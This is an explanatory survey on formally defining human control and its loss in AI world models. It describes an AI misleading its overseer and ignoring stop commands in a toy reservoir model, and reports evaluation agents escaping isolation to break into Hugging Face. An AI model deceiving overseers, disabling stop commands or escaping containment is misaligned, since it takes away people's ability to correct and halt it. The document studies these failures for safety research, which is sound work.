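# Formal Definitions of Human Control and Loss of Control in AI World Models

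## World models, safety specifications and a worked example

Formal definitions of human control try to state mathematically when people can still direct, correct or stop an AI system, and when they no longer can. Interest in them comes largely from AI safety, where some researchers want to prove that a system will not cause a catastrophe before anyone lets it act. Such a proof needs an exact statement of the catastrophe. Engineers can write one for an overheating boiler fairly easily, but loss of human control is harder to specify because no instrument measures it and people who discuss it rarely say exactly what they mean. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that even extensive discussions do not first establish what control is, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls notions of safety centred on control "somewhat nebulous".

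Several fields offer candidate definitions of human control. Information theory has a measure of how much a person's actions change the world, control engineering has tests for which states an operator can reach, and logic has formal languages for describing what a group can bring about regardless of what everyone else does. Each needs a mathematical description of the world before it can be applied.

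### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

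The proposal stems from a doubt about testing, which can reveal bad behaviour but cannot show that none remains. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues want a standard closer to the one for aircraft and nuclear plants, whose developers must make a positive case for safety.

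With a world model, a verifier can check how a program's outputs affect its surroundings, including whether they lead to injuries or floods. Without one, the verifier can check only how the outputs depend on the program's inputs, for instance that an image classifier gives the same answer when a few pixels change.

An appendix to the paper writes the components as functions. Let A be the set of actions open to the AI, S the set of states of the world and O the set of observations. Then:

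- A policy is a function π: (O × A)\* × O → Δ(A). It takes the whole record of past observations and actions, plus the latest observation, and returns probabilities for the next action.
- A world model is a function m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). It takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state.
- A specification is a function ψ: Π × M → [0,1], where Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. It gives each pair a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a catastrophe.
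- A verifier is an algorithm that computes or estimates ψ(π, m), possibly only as a range.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's answer falls in a permissible set, say below one in a million.

Two details of this definition matter for control. First, the world model returns a *set* of distributions because its builders will know the odds of some events and not of others. A single distribution is enough for events with known odds, but for the rest the verifier has to check every distribution in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in this second way. Second, ψ takes a whole policy and a whole model as inputs, so a specification can depend on what the AI would do in circumstances that never arise. This allows a wider range of specifications than a list of forbidden states would.

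The verifier's proof applies only to the model. If the model omits a way in which the dam can fail, the dam may fail even though the proof that it holds is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is one day and ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 69% over a year.

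The paper grades each component by how much safety it would give if it worked. World models range from level 0, where assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data, through causal models that human experts have fully audited (level 3), to models proven to soundly simplify the laws of physics (level 4). Level 5 uses no world model and requires specifications that hold in every possible world. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9. According to the paper, only levels 8 to 10 are strong enough.

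### Reading a condition off a state

A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, at the model's level of detail. A *transition* is a step from one state to the next. A *trace* is the complete sequence of states in one run of the model. A *policy* is the rule an agent actually follows to choose its actions, and a *strategy* is a rule it could follow. A *state predicate* is a condition that is true or false of each individual state.

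A specification might require the temperature of a boiler to stay below 90 degrees. If the model has a variable T for the temperature, "T < 90" is a state predicate, because the state alone determines whether it is true. "Stay" means that the predicate must hold in every state of the trace. The verifier must then determine whether the system can ever reach a state with T at 90 or above, which is a well-defined question even though the search may be enormous.

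David Dalrymple ("davidad") once hoped that safety from catastrophe would work the same way. *Safety first*, an Alignment Forum post that collects his remarks, reports his analogy that a person who understands nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound pressure below 80 decibels. His more general "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" holds that there are features of a finite trace, all intelligible to people and never greater than 0, such that humanity is very probably safe from extinction if all of them stay near 0. Such a feature is easy to write for the boiler: min(0, 90 − *T*), where *T* is the highest temperature on the trace. It equals 0 if the boiler never overheats and is negative if it does.

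A model could record where each operator stands, what each screen shows and which switches are closed, and still have no variable for "people remain in control". One could substitute "the operator can reach the off switch", but the switch may have no working connection to the machine. Even if it does, the operator may not know that anything calls for switching the machine off. Control seems to depend on what would happen if people chose differently and on whether they know enough to choose, while a state that lists only physical facts records what they did choose. This suggests, but does not prove, that no state predicate can capture control.

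### What the proposal says about specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. The right-hand column below adds an example of what a requirement about human control might look like at each level.

| Level | What serves as the specification | Applied to human control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Judges watch the system and say whether people still seem to be in charge |
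| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | The sentence "people remain in control", with an AI model to decide what it means |
| 3 | Hand-written formal conditions for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | "The gates lock within a minute of a stop command" |
| 4 | Probabilistic logic with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | A formula with a learned predicate "in control" inside it |
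| 5 | Compositional specifications that an AI writes and people audit part by part | A definition of control put together from parts that people have checked |
| 6 | Hand-written formal conditions for comprehensive properties, at considerable effort | A full definition of human control |
| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | Control to whatever extent people want it |

Level 3 is routine engineering, and the paper describes near-term uses for it, such as AI hardware with a remote kill switch. Such a switch is one means of control. Most of the definitions of control that researchers have proposed are meant for level 6, or would supply the concept that level 4 leaves to a neural network.

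The proposal allows specifications to be written in several formal languages. One is probabilistic computation tree logic, which can express the requirement that, with probability at least 0.99, every stop command leads to a halt within a day. Specifications can also use causal counterfactual queries, which ask what would have happened had the AI acted otherwise, and *hyperproperties*, which are conditions on a whole set of traces that can't be checked one trace at a time. For example, a hyperproperty could require that histories which differ in the human's command also differ in what the machine does. Reward functions, the usual way of telling a learning system what to aim for, typically cannot express these things. So if loss of control has no specification yet, the reason is probably not that the available languages are too limited.

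The concepts are hard to define formally. The paper's main example is harm. A requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice needs a formal definition of harm, which has contested edge cases. The paper says similar problems affect the requirements that an AI never lie and that it always follow human instructions. Following human instructions is close to human control, but the paper does not discuss it further.

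The paper does define harm, adapting work by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern. The definition uses a causal model, which has variables and equations describing how each depends on others. It also assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to every outcome and sets a default utility that represents what is normal in the context. An event causes harm if the actual outcome is worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. The paper calls this only a starting point. Formalising harm this way requires utilities and a default, which no description of the physical facts contains. The definition would not work for control, because a town whose machines ignore every instruction suffers no harm under it as long as the town's outcomes are no worse than the default.

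A proxy for control is something that usually accompanies it and is easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn against relying on proxies, citing Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy may match people's judgement well in ordinary situations but reliably diverge from it when a capable system optimises for it. For example, obeying a high share of stop commands is a good sign in today's machines, but a strong planner can reach 100% either by obeying or by making sure that nobody ever sees a reason to give the command. The paper concludes that a specification may have to be very accurate before it is safe to use with systems that plan well. It also requires specifications to have a ceiling, so that a system can satisfy one completely and gain nothing by pushing further. A ceiling reduces the incentive to exploit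 a proxy but does not make the proxy an accurate measure of control.

### Whether the programme has specified loss of control

The 2024 paper describes eight sample applications, including translating computer code, driving cars, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stabilising the climate. None has a specification about loss of control, although the paper cites permanent human disempowerment as one reason to seek guarantees.

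The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), aims to challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify real-world safety. Its example specification puts an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unhurt had the AI done nothing. Replacing "injured" with "no longer in control" would bound the probability that an AI takes control away from people, but only if the modelling language could define loss of control as a predicate on states, as it must for injury. Control has no such definition, and it may not be a predicate on states at all.

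The programme's theory strand has concentrated on languages for writing models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, with titles such as "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic", and no title mentions human control or its loss. Titles are weak evidence of a project's content, but the list is consistent with a division of labour in which theorists build the language and leave its users to define difficult predicates such as human control.

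Since then the programme has moved further from the question. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than he expected, that ARIA had dropped the strand meant to develop specialised machine learning, and that his leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall. ARIA (2026) reported that he had handed the programme to Nora Ammann by the end of April 2026. Ammann's restatement of the thesis in May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, still uses probabilistic temporal logic and counterfactual queries as specifications, and starts with cybersecurity. It contains no specification for loss of control. The worry appears in another form in the social science part of the programme, which includes the question of whether institutions can absorb the new tools without losing the channels through which people now keep those institutions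 roughly in line with their interests.

Dalrymple's earlier writing also proposed a specification based on boundaries. It would forbid the AI to cross the boundary between a living system and its surroundings. He hoped to define this boundary with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside once those variables are known. According to *Safety first*, the specification would rule out deaths from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, which happens inside the boundary. He meant it to secure survival, and it may be promising for that purpose. It would not obviously secure human control, because an AI can stop following human instructions without crossing anyone's boundary.

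So the framework has a place for a definition of control, and ARIA's two theses leave that place empty.

### The reservoir model

Ammann's thesis includes water operations among its possible applications, and a reservoir is a convenient small test for definitions of control. The model here is made up for that purpose and is not meant as an engineering model.

An AI runs a city reservoir by operating the gates of its dam. Each day a human gives it one of three commands. *Low* and *high* set the water level for that day. *Stop* is meant to halt the AI until the next morning, with the gates locked in place, the water level unchanged and the city still supplied with water. Each day the dam is unsound with probability 0.1, independently of other days. Operating the gates is dangerous when the dam is unsound and harmless otherwise, so *stop* is the right command on exactly the unsound days.

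The AI can inspect the dam but the human cannot. Each morning, before the human gives the command, the AI reports "sound" or "unsound". Apart from the report, the human sees the water level, whether the AI is running and whether the city has water. The human's policy is to command a stop when the AI reports "unsound" and otherwise to choose low or high as the city needs. The human could use other strategies, such as commanding a stop every day to be safe.

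The AI's behaviour by day depends on which of five situations holds.

| Situation | Low | High | Stop | Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive | Level low | Level high | AI halts, level unchanged | True |
| Stop ignored | Level low | Level high | AI keeps running, level unchanged | True |
| Overseer misled | Level low | Level high | AI halts, level unchanged | Always "sound" |
| Shutdown costly | Level low | Level high | AI halts, level unchanged, city has no water that day | True |
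| Commands ignored | Level high | Level high | AI keeps running, level high | True |

In Overseer misled the stop command works perfectly well. The human never uses it, because the report that would prompt it never comes.

Each night the AI can either leave things as they are or switch itself off for good. If the situation is Responsive, it can also bring about any one of the other four situations from the next morning on, which gives it six options instead of two. These changes always succeed and nothing reverses them. Once the AI has switched itself off it has no options, and the model does not cover how the city manages afterwards.

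In the notation of guaranteed safe AI, the actions in A are these overnight choices. A state, taken each evening while the AI is in service, lists the situation, the condition of the dam, the report, the command, the water level, whether the AI ran or halted, and whether the city had water. "Off" is a separate state. The odds that the dam is sound are known, so the model assigns them a probability. The odds of each command are unknown, so the model returns a set of distributions, one for each rule by which the human might answer the two possible reports. With three possible commands for each of two reports, there are nine such rules. To predict what will happen, one selects the rule that the human actually follows.

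One trace starts on Monday, when the situation is Responsive and the dam is sound. The AI reports "sound", the human commands a high level, and the level is high. Overnight, the AI changes the situation from Responsive to Overseer misled. On Tuesday the dam is unsound, but the AI still reports "sound". The human again commands a high level, and the gates move even though the dam cannot safely hold it.

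"The dam is unsound and the AI is running" is a state predicate, so it can be read directly from the state, and a verifier could already work with a specification based on it. A dangerous day is one on which this predicate holds. If the human follows the policy above and the AI leaves the situation alone, dangerous days never occur in Responsive or in Shutdown costly. In each of the other three situations, each day has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous, so the chance of at least one dangerous day in a week is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

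It is a specification of dam safety, though. If engineers rebuilt the dam so that it was never unsound, there would be no dangerous days in any of the five situations, including Commands ignored, where the human's commands have no effect.

A more sophisticated condition on the day's readings won't fix this. On a day when the dam is sound and the human commands a high level, all five situations have the same readings: the report is "sound", the level is high, the AI is running and the city has water. Any condition on those readings therefore gives all five the same verdict. Defining control as "the situation is Responsive" would separate them, but only because someone had already judged the five cases by hand and labelled them in the model. That definition would not help with a model that had no labels.

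## What people mean by control and by losing it

Anyone who labels the Responsive reservoir as under human control, and the other four situations as not, already has some idea of control, which a formula should match. Policymakers, lawyers and safety engineers have tried to put that idea into words, but their definitions differ considerably. In an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI policy practitioner called loss of control "poorly defined to date". *Signals in the Noise* also notes that the term, read literally, covers a chatbot that bypasses one of its guardrails.

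In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked to other industries for a definition of "loss of control" and found no common one. In cybersecurity the phrase can mean that someone has gained unauthorised access to personal data, in the car industry that a vehicle has swerved from its driver's intended path, and in aviation that an aircraft has left its flight path.

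### Control of a machine and control of one's affairs

Most definitions written for AI concern control over an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as a situation where one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This is probably the most widely quoted definition, but it uses the word "control" without explaining what it means for a system to be under someone's control.

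The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), is more informative. It describes loss of control as the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A person could try to do each of these things, so one can at least imagine checking whether the ability remains. But people can lose these abilities without noticing if they never try to use them. The code also does not say which humans it means, or whether losing one of the three abilities is enough, so it is unclear whether a company that can shut down a model but cannot direct it has lost control.

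*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report certain incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These include "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The law doesn't define loss of control. The closest it comes is a clause on catastrophic risk, which covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Both provisions require harm, so a model that stopped obeying anyone but caused no harm would meet neither.

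Some researchers hold that control also requires predictability. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, so a system that is merely erratic would qualify. But people can predict behaviour they don't control, as a passenger can predict a train's route without having any say in it.

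Safety engineers describe control in more detail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STAMP, a method that safety-critical industries have used for decades. STAMP describes an organisation or machine as a control structure. Sensors report on a process to a controller, the controller updates its model of the process and decides what to do, and actuators carry out the decision. The controller's job is to keep the process within bounds called safety constraints, and it has lost control if the process leaves them.

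This approach shows where control failed. The controller may have had a false picture of the process, the actuator may not have worked, or the signal may have arrived too late. Sometimes no component is faulty, because an AI can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard through its interaction with other parts. The method's weakness here is that it takes the safety constraints as given. A system can meet them all while ignoring every command, as with the dam-safety condition in the reservoir model. Engineers could add the constraint "the AI stays under human control", but then they would have to define human control.

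*Reframing AI Loss of Control* starts from people's goals instead of from machines. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A farmer who cannot cook stays hungry however good the harvest, so influence over the fields is only part of what he needs. The paper lists four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals and to change them later.
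- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs their plans, which the paper calls requisite variety, a term from cybernetics.
- The parts of the system they rely on must have goals that fit together well enough.

One person, a coordinated group or humanity as a whole can set the goals. In the paper, control is always relative to who has it and at what level. For example, a firm can lose control of its accounts while its owners keep control of the firm.

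This definition distinguishes losing control of a machine from losing the ability to get what one wants, which discussions of AI often conflate. People might lose control of a machine and still be able to get what they want. They might also lose that ability through enough disruption, without any AI gaining control. But the definition is broad enough to include a drought, which also stops farmers from reliably achieving their goals. Few people would call that a loss of control in the sense that worries AI safety researchers.

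### Severity, duration and recovery

The definitions differ most on recovery. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which the 2026 edition replaced with a condition about how costly regaining control would be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies incidents by whether recovery is "extremely costly" or "impossible", and notes that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction. The EU code's definition does not mention recovery, but the code elsewhere lists irreversibility among several features that can make any systemic risk worse.

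Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. They derived these by placing 12 concrete scenarios from the literature on two scales: severity, which reflects how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which reflects how hard it is to stop the harm. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction. They separate deviations from bounded losses at the level of economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national in scale.

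This scheme is sensible for emergency planning, but it works less well as a definition of control because both scales measure harm, and people may escape harm even when machines ignore them. The scheme also excludes human disempowerment, on the grounds that disempowerment is too uncertain.

The table compares the six main definitions. "Open" means that the definition sets no condition.

| Definition | Who loses control | Over what | For how long | Recovery |
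| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Everyone | One or more general-purpose AI systems | Until someone regains control, if anyone does | Extremely costly or impossible |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | "Humans" | A model | Open | Open |
| State of California | The developer or user, going by the clause on catastrophic risk | A frontier model | Open | Open |
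| Stix and colleagues | People in general | An AI system and the harm it does | Briefly (deviation) to permanently (strict) | Fairly easy, difficult or impossible |
| Barrett and colleagues | The controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a machine | The process it is supposed to regulate | While the process is outside its safety constraints | Open |
| *Reframing AI Loss of Control* | A person, a group or humanity | Their own goals | While they cannot set goals or reach them | Open |

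### Gradual disempowerment

The Safety Report distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems undermine human oversight, for example by deceiving their monitors or resisting shutdown. In the passive kind, people rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that their control weakens even though the AI does nothing to undermine it. The report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind.

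*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) is the best-known account of the passive kind. It argues that small, steady improvements in AI could eventually leave people unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, even if no AI system ever seeks power. Economies, cultures and states would drift away from what people want because the incentives that shape them would change.

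Suppose firms replace staff with AI because their competitors do. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so the government depends less on taxing wages and has less reason to listen to the people who used to earn them. Those people can still vote, but officials increasingly take advice from AI systems that few voters understand. Each step might look reasonable to whoever takes it, and the AI systems follow their orders throughout.

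That last feature makes gradual disempowerment hard to fit under most of the definitions. Each AI system could remain fully under its owner's direction. Developers would then keep every ability the EU code mentions, and no system would be outside anyone's control. People would still lose influence over the institutions that the systems run. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* can describe this, because humanity as a whole would be losing the ability to set and reach its goals.

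*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a final stage called permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. This need not involve harm in the ordinary sense, since people may survive and even prosper. Whether the process would go that far is uncertain, but a definition of control should be able to describe this outcome even if it never happens.

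### A test case from July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and acted to contain them.

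This was probably not a loss of control under the Safety Report's definition, because regaining control seems to have been neither impossible nor extremely costly once OpenAI knew what had happened. California's reporting category does not seem to cover it either, because the break-in is not known to have injured anyone. Under Stix and colleagues' scheme, it would be a deviation, or a bounded loss if the damage turned out to be large enough.

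The other definitions are broader. A STAMP analyst would treat isolation as a safety constraint that the agents violated. On the goal-based definition, OpenAI lost control of its evaluation and Hugging Face lost control of some of its own systems, while humanity's control over its affairs hardly changed. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The incident fits the first half of that definition well, but whether it fits the second depends on how loosely one reads "potentially".

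The EU code's definition is the hardest to apply here, because OpenAI was not reliably directing the agents during the attack but could presumably have shut them down had it known. Whether or not the incident counts as a loss of control, the code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

A scale of warning levels has a different problem, because some incidents are hard to assign to one level. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes loss of control as a state in which an operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. Its scale runs from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, at which control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures don't work. Level 1 is for warning signs seen only in research or controlled evaluations,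 and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The July incident is hard to place between these two levels because the agents were in an evaluation but broke into a real company.

### Seven tests

Despite these disagreements, people agree enough to say what a definition of human control should get right. Each of the seven cases below comes with the verdict most people would probably give. None of the verdicts requires harm, because a verifier that recognised a loss of control only by the damage would recognise it too late. Nor do they require the loss to be permanent. Permanence is a further condition on how a history continues, which can be added once it is clear what control is.

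1. *An override no longer works, but nobody ever uses it.* The definition should report a loss. If a fire extinguisher is empty, its owner lacks protection all year and not just on the day of the fire. In the same way, people lose the ability to stop a machine when the stop command stops working, as in the reservoir's Stop ignored situation. A definition that looked only at commands people had actually given would find a perfect record of obedience.

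2. *The AI misleads the overseer.* This is also a loss, even if every switch works. People can use an override properly only if they can tell when they need it. STAMP handles the case naturally, as a controller with a false picture of the process. The EU code is less clear. It names deception as something from which loss of control may emerge, but it lists large-scale manipulation of people as a separate risk, and a misled overseer still has the power to shut the model down.

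3. *Shutdown has become too costly to use.* If stopping the AI would leave a city without water, officials may have the legal right and the technical means to stop it and still be unable to do so in practice. The Safety Report applies similar reasoning to recovery when it treats "extremely costly" like "impossible". The difficulty is that almost every shutdown costs something. A definition has to say how much is too much, perhaps by comparing the cost of stopping with the danger of carrying on, and the laws of physics won't supply that threshold.

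4. *The AI happens to do what people want but would not respond to them.* In the reservoir's Commands ignored situation, suppose that the city always wants the water high. Everyone is satisfied, but nobody is in control, because the level would stay high if the city changed its mind. This is where the phrase "not a foregone conclusion" in the goal-based definition is useful: reaching a goal is no evidence of control if the same thing would have happened anyway. One might object that a machine which reliably gives people what they want is all the control anyone needs. If it tracks their wishes as those change, however, then it does respond to them, and the case is no longer this one.

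5. *Control has passed to a few people.* Here the Safety Report's wording gives the wrong answer, since a system that obeys a single dictator is not outside of anyone's control. Some people would prefer to call this tyranny and keep the term "loss of control" for machines. That is a reasonable choice of words, but for everyone except the dictator the position is much the same, as they can neither direct the system nor stop it. A definition should therefore specify whose control it measures, and report a loss for the public even when a small group has more control than ever.

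6. *Control erodes slowly, with no decisive moment.* Gradual disempowerment is the reason for this test. Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that influence is measurable and that people lose 5% of what remains each year. After 20 years they have about 36% of what they started with, yet a check that compared each year with the one before, and tolerated changes of up to 5%, would never raise an alarm. A definition needs either a measure of how much control people have or a way to compare the present with the distant past. Finding the exact day on which control ended should not be necessary, since there may be no such day.

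7. *People delegate a task and can take it back.* The definition should report no loss. Otherwise it would object to autopilots, thermostats and most employees. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about disempowerment, which delegation alone does not establish so long as people keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Whether people *can* take a task back is partly a question about their skills. The Safety Report cites a clinical study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. A decline of that size leaves the task recoverable, but a profession that had stopped training its members to read scans at all would be a different matter. The test also guards against an easy way out, because a definition that reported a loss in every situation would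 pass the other six.

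## Empowerment, or how much a person's actions can change the world

If people can lose control through a broken override that nobody has tried to use, a definition of control has to cover what their actions could do as well as what those actions have done. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of what an agent's actions could do and called it *empowerment*. They were thinking of animals and robots, and wanted a quantity worth increasing even for an agent with no particular task. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would prefer to own even when they have no bottle to open.

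### Mutual information and channel capacity

The definition comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability that X takes the value x. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, three equally likely outcomes have log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0.

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and a later state S it is

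I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains, on average, once one knows the action. If someone turns a working light on or off with equal probability, the mutual information between the switch and the light is 1 bit. If the wire is cut, it is 0. But it is also 0 if the switch works and its owner always leaves it on, because the light is then on in any case and the position of the switch tells an observer nothing new. Mutual information depends on people's habits as well as on the wiring.

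*Channel capacity* removes the dependence on habits. In information theory a channel is anything that turns inputs into outputs, and its capacity is the largest mutual information that any probability distribution over the inputs can produce. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that leads from a person's actions to the later state of the world:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), over all distributions p(a),

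where s is the present state and S′ the later one. The working light switch has a capacity of 1 bit whatever its owner does with it. Only causal influence counts. If a third thing drives both the action and the later state, the correlation between them is no sign of influence, so the calculation sets the action from outside and asks what follows.

Many actions take time to have an effect. In *n-step* empowerment, A is a whole sequence of n actions, chosen in advance, and S′ is the state after the last of them. Klyubin and his colleagues first illustrated this with a maze, where an agent can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. When nothing is random, as in the maze, capacity is log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach. Far from any wall, the agent can reach 5 squares in one step, which is 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 sequences, but many of these end on the same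 square, so the agent can reach only 13 squares, or 3.70 bits. From a corner, it can reach 6 squares in two steps, or 2.58 bits.

### The reservoir in bits

In the reservoir model, the actions are the three commands, and the outcome is the day's water level, whether the AI ran or halted, and whether the city had water. The table's last column gives the mutual information under the human's actual policy, assuming the city needs low and high water equally often and unpredictably.

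| Situation | What the human can bring about in a day | Empowerment | Mutual information under the human's actual policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive | Level low, level high, or AI halted | 1.58 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Overseer misled | Level low, level high, or AI halted | 1.58 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Shutdown costly | Level low, level high, or AI halted and no water | 1.58 bits | 1.37 bits |
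| Stop ignored | Level low or level high | 1 bit | 0.99 bits |
| Commands ignored | Level high | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In Stop ignored, *stop* has the same effect as asking for yesterday's level again, so it adds no third outcome.

Two of these values match intuition well. Stop ignored scores lower than Responsive even if the human never has occasion to command a stop, and Commands ignored scores 0 even if the city is perfectly happy with high water. (Computer security has a name for zero influence of this kind, noninterference.)

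Empowerment clearly fails as a measure in Overseer misled. The case scores the full 1.58 bits because the maximum ranges over everything the human *could* do, and the human could still command a stop. The maximizing distribution has the human give each command a third of the time, regardless of the reports. No sensible person would run a reservoir that way, and a human who hears "sound" every morning will never command a stop. The original definition does include some perception, since Klyubin and his colleagues took S′ to be what the agent's own sensors register, but that only covers noticing the effects of an action afterwards. The misled human can see what each command does but has no reason to give the right one.

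Shutdown costly also scores 1.58 bits, because a city without water is one more distinguishable outcome. A version of Responsive in which *low* raised the water and *high* lowered it would get the same score. A human who knew about the swap could allow for it, but one who didn't would get the wrong level every day.

When outcomes are partly random, counting them is not enough to find the capacity. Suppose that yesterday's level was low and that *stop* works only half the time, with the AI otherwise continuing at the low level. The capacity is usually found with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves a distribution over actions step by step. It starts by giving each command a probability of one third. It then scores each command by how much its distribution of outcomes differs from the average distribution. The scores are 1.58 for *high*, 1.00 for *low* and 0.79 for *stop*, which has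 the same outcome as *low* half the time. The algorithm multiplies each probability by 2 to the power of the score, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and repeats. The probabilities settle at about 0.44 for *high*, 0.33 for *low* and 0.22 for *stop*, with a capacity of 1.17 bits. So a stop command that works half the time adds 0.17 bits to the capacity, while one that always works adds 0.58.

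### Empowerment as an AI's objective

Several researchers have proposed AIs that try to increase a person's empowerment. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) was an early proposal. In place of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, it combined three quantities: the robot's own empowerment, so that it preserves itself; the human's empowerment, so that it protects the human; and the human's influence over the robot, so that it responds to what the human does. One attraction was that the robot would not need to understand human language or conventions. Salge and Polani offered proof-of-principle scenarios and did not claim to have a finished system.

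To their knowledge, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) were the first to test the idea with real users, in *AvE*. They wanted an assistant that could help a person without inferring the person's goal. In their first experiment, a simulated human tried to reach a goal in a grid of squares where blocks stood in the way. Only the assistant could move the blocks, but it could not see the goal. It estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. In 100 trials with the human walled in at the centre of the grid, the human reached the goal every time, in 4.8 steps on average. With an assistant that inferred the goal from the human's movements, the average fell to 2.57 steps when there were only two candidate goals and one was correct. When that assistant had to consider every square as a possible goal, the human reached the goal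 in only 50% of trials. The assistant sometimes put a block on the goal, and the human then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clues.

The second experiment used *Lunar Lander*, a video game where players fire thrusters to land a craft between two flags. An AI copilot, which could not see the flags, sometimes overrode the player's inputs. Exact capacity was too slow to compute during play, so Du and colleagues instead used the variance in the lander's final position over 10 random continuations. Twenty people played 50 games with each of two copilots. They landed successfully in 17% of games with an ordinary copilot and in 33% with one that also received the empowerment bonus, a highly significant difference.

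It is less clear whether the players had more *control*. They rated their control of the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 without, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of survey questions. Some said that the copilot steadied the craft but gave them less control of the side thrusters. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, presumably because a hovering craft has many more possible futures than a landed one. Salge and colleagues had already warned that a system maximising empowerment will not seek out a goal state that offers little empowerment.

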